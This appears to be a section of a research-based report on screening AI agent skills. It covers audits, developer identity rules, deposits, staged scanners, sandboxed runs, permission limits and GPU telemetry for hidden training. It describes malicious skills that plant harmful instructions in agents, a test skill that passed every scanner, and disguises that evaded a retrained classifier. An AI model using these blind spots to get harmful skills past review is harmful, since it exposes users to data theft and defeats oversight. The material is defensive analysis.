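Some audits give the wrong result even when the auditor is careful. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, compare auditing to a home exam in which students report their own scores and the teacher can retest a few of them in class. They require that an honest student never gets a lower grade than their ability deserves. If the retest measures ability perfectly, they can identify the best trade-off between accurate grades and few retests. The problem is much harder if a good student can do badly on a retest, and the mechanisms they offer for that case perform well but may not be the best possible.

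An auditor can look to see whether a hiring tool has a ranking screen, so that part of triage is like the perfect retest. Whether a search ordered by match is only "preparatory" is a matter of interpretation, and the files may not show a builder's intentions at all. A severe penalty would be hard to justify in cases like the flagged skills on which Etteib and colleagues' reviewers could not agree. Δ is therefore low in such cases, and deterrence requires more detection where detection is least reliable.

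Das and colleagues note that if the penalty doesn't depend on the person's true type, an audit only needs to show that the claim was false. For example, a registry can penalise a builder who falsely states that a skill makes no network requests, even if the registry hasn't established what the skill is for. The registry will therefore get more deterrence from declarations about specific, checkable facts than from a general promise that a skill is safe.

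### Identity checks

A platform can give anonymous builders more to lose by making identities harder to replace. Google (2025) argues that without verification, people whose harmful apps it removes "can spin up new harmful apps instantly". Its new rule for Android requires developers to verify their identity and register their apps, including apps they distribute outside Google's own store. Google's *Understanding Android developer verification* compares this to an airport ID check, which is separate from bag screening, because it confirms the developer's identity without checking the app's contents.

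Android's developer verification rule took effect at participating app stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand on 30 September 2026 and will start to expand worldwide in January 2027 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*). Google says verification has already worked on its own store, but it is too soon to judge the wider scheme after two months.

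An identity check raises the penalty in the formula indirectly, by making a ban last, so that a builder who fails an audit also loses any future profit from the platform, and by giving a court or regulator somebody to pursue. A lasting ban helps even when it doesn't deter. At a detection rate of 70%, a builder who can keep making new identities eventually gets through, while one who gets a single attempt succeeds 30% of the time.

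Registration also burdens honest developers. It involves a fee, a government ID and evidence of the developer's private signing key, according to Nextcloud, a software company that signed an open letter against the scheme with more than 30 other organisations. EFF, a digital rights group, expects some volunteers and small teams to stop developing for Android. It adds that some developers don't use their legal names and others have good reason not to hand over personal data. TechRadar's *Proton, Tor, AdGuard among 40+ asking Google* reports that the letter mentions activists in countries that criminalise work on internet freedom. More accurate audits would not protect these activists if a government obtained the list of names.

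The signatories also worry about suspensions and rejections that would follow developers across every distribution channel, according to CADE's *Civil society groups oppose Google’s planned mandatory developer registration for Android*. This again raises the problem of false accusations, because an honest developer banned by mistake would find the ban as hard to escape as a thief would.

Google reports that registered apps make up over 99% of Android installs. That figure is a poor measure of the burden on small developers, because an app with 30 users hardly affects the percentage.

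### Deposits, liability and limited access

A registry could also require a deposit and keep it if an audit exposes a false claim. Unlike a fine, a deposit works on builders who can't be found or have no money left, because the registry already holds the money. Suppose acceptance is worth $1,000 to a thief and faking costs $200. Without a deposit, audits would need to detect 80% of fakes to deter the thief. A $25 deposit, the size of Google's registration fee, would lower that only to 78%, while a $1,000 deposit would lower it to 40%.

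An honest builder eventually gets the deposit back, unless an audit wrongly accuses them. At the 2% rate of false accusations used above, the average loss is $20. Raising the $1,000 is the larger obstacle. It is easy for a company but may be impossible for a student who wants to publish a free skill. The deposit would keep that student out, while a thief who expects to steal $10,000 could accept losing it.

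Legal liability costs a careful small builder little at the start. It can greatly increase how much a company with assets stands to lose, such as the maker of a hiring tool under the AI Act, but it does almost nothing to deter an anonymous thief.

Platforms can reduce the burden by requiring less of builders who request less access. Google offers students and hobbyists an account with no fee or ID check, but they can share their apps with at most 50 devices. Experienced users can also install unregistered apps after accepting the risk.

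The exam model of Meir and colleagues helps explain why this works. Their best mechanism gives every student a minimum grade without a retest and checks only those who claim more, checking higher claims more often. Suppose a registry similarly offers every builder a limited listing worth 0.2 without an audit, while a full listing is worth 1. If the registry can only remove a dishonest builder's listing, it must check 80% of claims for a full listing, assuming its checks are perfect. Raising the limited listing's value to 0.5 lowers the rate to 50%, because builders have more to lose by lying. Adding a penalty of 1 lowers it further, to 25%.

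In exchange for those savings, the registry gives harmful builders the limited listing too. A cap of 50 devices greatly reduces the damage from a scam that depends on reaching thousands of people, but it protects little against a builder who wants to steal from one particular company.

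## What checks after the first classification add

Audits and penalties change what a builder stands to lose. A registry can also run slower checks on the deployment itself before publication, and more checks once people are using it.

### Why a verdict goes out of date

A scanner's result applies only to the files as they were when scanned. The builder can publish a new version later, and a service the deployment contacts can change what it returns even if the builder's files stay the same. Users can also put the deployment to a new use, such as when an employer ranks applicants with a tool approved only for organising CVs.

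Updates are common, and many are substantial. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skill Evolution*, traced the history of 7,959 public skill files and found that at least 40% had more than one version. The median gap between versions was under three days, but two-thirds of the revisions came more than a week after the first version, when an initial review might well be over. Of the 2,608 revised skills they compared, 55% had gained or lost a rule or procedural step.

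Such edits change what agents do. In tests of four agents on tasks to which a newly added rule applied, the rule raised the share of runs in which an agent took the required action by 16 to 36 percentage points. The median revised skill had grown by only 18 words, so a small edit after approval can matter. The study covered ordinary maintenance and did not look for malicious edits.

A verdict on a skill can go out of date even if the skill and its purpose stay the same, because agents pass data between skills. In *Scan Before You Install*, Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026) looked for skills that posed little or no risk alone but were unsafe together, and found two such combinations among 1,587 skills from popular GitHub repositories. A registry that reviews each skill separately would miss them.

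In June 2026, the security firm AIR reported that a harmless test skill had passed every scanner the firm tried and reached about 26,000 agents (Constantin, 2026, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*).

Many malicious skills disappear later. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) describes a scan of 66,157 ClawHub skills collected on 20 April 2026, in which reviewers confirmed 627 as malicious. By 15 July, only 23 of these were still identifiable in the registry, which labelled 19 malicious and four suspicious. Two publishers had contributed 88% of the 627, and all of their malicious skills were gone, so action against two accounts could explain most of the drop. It is unclear how many people had installed the skills before they disappeared.

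Removing a skill from a registry may not affect copies people already have. According to *From Registry to Repository* (2026), 53% of the skills people adopted into their own projects received no updates afterwards. The paper recommends that users set up alerts for changes to the original.

### Staged review

A first classification can be crude and use little compute if later stages correct its mistakes. For example, SkillSieve, Hou and Yang's ClawHub pipeline, starts with pattern checks, then asks a language model four questions, then uses a three-model vote. It combines the four answers into a weighted average, giving the most weight (35%) to whether the instructions match the stated purpose. Skills that score at least 0.4 go to the vote.

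In the test on 390 skills, the four questions cleared 78 of the 106 benign skills the first stage had sent on, and none of the malicious ones. After the vote, precision was 91.2% and sensitivity 94.5%. The three models agreed immediately on 76 of the 83 skills they checked. One of the four skills left for human review was malicious, and a simple majority vote would have cleared it.

Checking a skill costs about 0.6 cents on average, because most skills never get past the first stage, which uses no paid language model. A skill that gets further costs about 4 cents. Hou and Yang estimate that checking all 49,592 skills in the archive would cost $297, compared with $496 if a single language model read every skill.

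Hou and Yang also generated 100 malicious skills with five kinds of disguise, and SkillSieve detected all of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they designed both the pipeline and the samples, and nobody revised a sample after seeing its score.

SkillSieve did much worse in a test by other researchers. Gandhi and colleagues report that it caught only 55.38% of the harmful cases in a 556-case set from another benchmark, though it wrongly flagged just 0.60% of the harmless ones. Skills cleared by the first stage get no further checks, so even perfect later stages can't raise the pipeline's sensitivity above the first stage's. A registry can get past that limit only by also sending some cleared skills, such as a random sample, to the later stages.

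Gandhi and colleagues built a scanner in which a language model can read a skill's instructions whether or not the static checks find anything. It caught 95.90% of the harmful cases in the same set and wrongly flagged 4.22% of the harmless ones. They were testing their own tool, so the comparison isn't neutral. In the scanner's final stage, a model must quote evidence from the skill's files to confirm each finding. They ran the scanner with and without this stage and found that adding it cut the false-positive rate from 33.5% to 4.6%, while the scanner still caught 96.0% of harmful skills. Such a second check is especially valuable when harmful deployments are rare.

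### Running the submission

Reading a file doesn't always show what an agent will do with it. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, a paper from November 2026, combined three kinds of analysis:

1. *Static analysis* compares the skill's files with 58,674 pattern rules.
2. *Dynamic analysis* runs the skill. An AI agent tries it out for up to five minutes in an isolated container, using dummy data. The agent skips any step that could do real harm and records what it skipped, while other software logs file changes and network traffic.
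3. *Agentic analysis* gives the evidence to a group of language models, which can look up further information before they reach a verdict.

The test set had 80 malicious and 60 benign skills. The baseline, Cisco's scanner with its default settings, had a recall of 0.91 and a false-positive rate of 0.55. To find out which evidence helped, Truong-Le and colleagues also ran their own system with parts removed.

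| System and evidence | Malicious skills caught, of 80 | Benign skills wrongly flagged, of 60 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cisco, default settings | 73 | 33 |
| Cisco with a language model | 68 | 40 |
| Agentic analysis of the skill's content alone | 54 | 21 |
| The same, plus static findings | 28 | 3 |
| The same, plus dynamic findings | 63 | 5 |
| Full hybrid, with both | 68 | 5 |

Running the skills helped most. Static findings alone made the language models too reluctant to flag skills, but adding them to the dynamic findings helped the models catch five more malicious skills. The full hybrid caught as many malicious skills as Cisco's scanner with a language model and raised an eighth as many false alarms. Some of that advantage may come from using stronger models, since the hybrid's verdicts came from a model with 122 billion parameters and Cisco's scanner used one with 8 billion.

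The test included only 60 benign skills, so the hybrid's actual false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 18%. If 0.5% of skills were malicious, about 5% of the hybrid's flags would be correct at the measured rates, compared with less than 1% for Cisco's scanner at default settings.

One of the five false alarms was a skill called research-lookup. Its instructions include a software vendor's installation command, and its code sends an access key to the service it uses. The dynamic analysis gave it a risk score of 27.5, below the threshold of 35 for malicious skills. In the final report, one finding described the installation command as benign, but others described it as an attack and sending the key as data theft. Although the extra evidence suggested that the skill was harmless, the models that assessed it gave a final verdict of "malware", with a score of 92.

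A clean run also doesn't prove that a skill is safe. Truong-Le and colleagues ran each skill once, and some behaviour appears only with particular inputs, accounts or outside services.

### Signals measured in use

A platform can measure some things directly while a deployment is in use. For example, a cloud provider may want to check a customer's claim that rented chips are only running finished AI models, not training new ones. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier on readings such as power draw, temperature and memory use from graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for most AI work. It was 98.2% accurate overall at separating training from other work, but only 43% accurate in the hardest adversarial case. These physical signals are harder to fake than a declaration because training needs more computation and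 uses about three times as much energy as running the model on the same amount of text. The results assume that the hardware prevents the customer from falsifying the readings.

### Limits on permissions

Permission limits can reduce harm even when triage gives a deployment the wrong label. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each skill comes with a list of the permissions it needs, such as reading files or sending data to a website. Before the agent acts, the software checks the action against the list, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user.

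Pan and colleagues tested SkillGuard with three agents and 50 skills to which an existing benchmark had added harmful instructions. With SkillGuard, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 35.3% to 20.7% when the instructions blended in with the rest of the skill, and from 36.7% to 18.0% when they were obvious. The researchers had written the permission lists for the original, safe skills, so the test resembles a harmful update to an approved skill whose permissions stay the same. The software approved every listed permission automatically, while a careful user might have refused some.

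Declarations are more informative when they are enforced. A skill can still use the network if its builder leaves network access off an ordinary form, but an enforced list blocks any access the builder didn't declare. A builder who needs the network to steal data therefore has to declare it, and triage can take that into account. This works only if the agent's own software enforces the list. Gandhi and colleagues assume that a skill's declared list of tools does not limit what it can do, because whether it does depends on the user's settings.

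Permission limits can't stop a skill from misusing access it legitimately needs. An email skill needs permission to send email, and a general permission also covers messages the user didn't want sent. Pan and colleagues suggest narrower permissions, such as access only to named websites. *SkillScope* (2026) sets limits for each task, because an action needed for one request may be unnecessary for another.

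A user can also repair or replace a risky skill instead of rejecting it. Gandhi and colleagues tried replacements, edits and changed settings for 55 weaknesses they had found in public skills. In 47 cases, the change blocked their test attack in all three trials and the skill still did its job.

### Review after updates

The strictest policy is to treat every changed skill as a new one. Under the scheme in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), an agent can't alter a skill during a session without a person's approval, and the altered skill must be verified again before the next session.

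The 7,959 skill files that Wang and colleagues sampled had at least 6,957 revisions, so reviewing every version would take nearly twice as many reviews as checking only the first. Some skills would need far more reviews than others. According to *Inside the Skill Market* (2026), 969 of the software-engineering skills on ClawHub had a single version, while one had 72. Some skills with many versions had been released repeatedly with no real changes.

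A registry could rescan every update automatically and ask a person to review only important changes. But deciding which changes are important is another classification problem, and builders can try to influence that decision too. It is hard even when nobody is trying to mislead the classifier. The classifier Wang and colleagues used to sort edits recognised fewer than a fifth of the added lines that stated an absolute or conditional rule.

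Reviewing new versions also doesn't help when an outside service changes, because there is no new version to review. Checks that run on a schedule, or whenever an agent loads a skill, cover more of these cases. They also benefit from any retraining the detector has had since the first scan. *SkillGate* (2026) presents a detector that checks skill files inside a coding agent at runtime. It limits expense by calling a language model selectively, 540 times for 1,650 files.

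### What the extra checks cost

Thorough checks can delay publication considerably. In the hybrid system, the language models took an average of 156 seconds per skill on eight data-centre GPUs, not counting the time spent running the skill. At that speed, processing ClawHub's 65,175 June listings one at a time would take about 117 days. If SkillSieve's first stage filtered the listings and sent on the same share as it did in Hou and Yang's archive, this would fall to about 16 days, but skills it wrongly cleared would get no further check. More hardware would shorten the wait but cost more.

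Permission checks add overhead every time somebody uses a skill. With SkillGuard, the agents processed 24.7% more text on average. One agent took nearly twice as long, while another finished 43% sooner because it tended to stop when SkillGuard blocked an action. The agents completed 80.6% of legitimate tasks, down from 87.1% without SkillGuard. The whole drop came from one agent, which completed 32 of 41 tasks instead of 40.

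The privacy risk of a check depends on where it runs. A test before publication can use dummy data, but a monitor on a user's computer sees real activity. Pan and colleagues suggest that the same checks could record which data each skill accessed, which would help an investigator but also create a sensitive log. GPU readings reveal less, since they contain neither the model nor its training data, but the provider can still learn from them what kind of work a customer is doing. SkillSieve's staged review sends suspicious skills to language models run by outside companies, which is harmless for a public skill but may be unacceptable for a company's internal agent.

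Every additional check brings false alarms. The GPU classifier wrongly identified 3.06% of non-training work as training. At that rate, a provider that checked one non-training job from each of 10,000 customers would wrongly accuse about 300 of them. The provider can raise the classifier's threshold to accuse fewer customers, but it will then miss more hidden training.

### Which checks faced builders who adapt

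Of the main checks with published results, only the GPU classifier faced an opponent who could respond to it.

| Check | Adversary in the test | Did the adversary adapt to the check? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SkillSieve | 100 disguised skills made by its designers | No |
| Hybrid analysis | Malicious skills from existing collections | No |
| GPU telemetry | New disguises over five rounds | Yes |
| SkillGuard | Harmful instructions from an existing benchmark | No |

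Truong-Le and colleagues say they did not test skills designed to get past their system. The evidence on updates comes from ordinary maintenance, so it doesn't show how often a second review would catch a builder who expects one.

In each round of the GPU study, the researchers designed new disguises, measured how well the existing classifier detected them, and then retrained it. The retrained classifier detected every disguise it had been trained on. The 43% figure is for an unfamiliar disguise in the last round, when the evader also knew how the previous classifier worked. That previous classifier had detected at least 98% of the unfamiliar disguises in its own round, but its detection rate against one of the new disguises was 6%.
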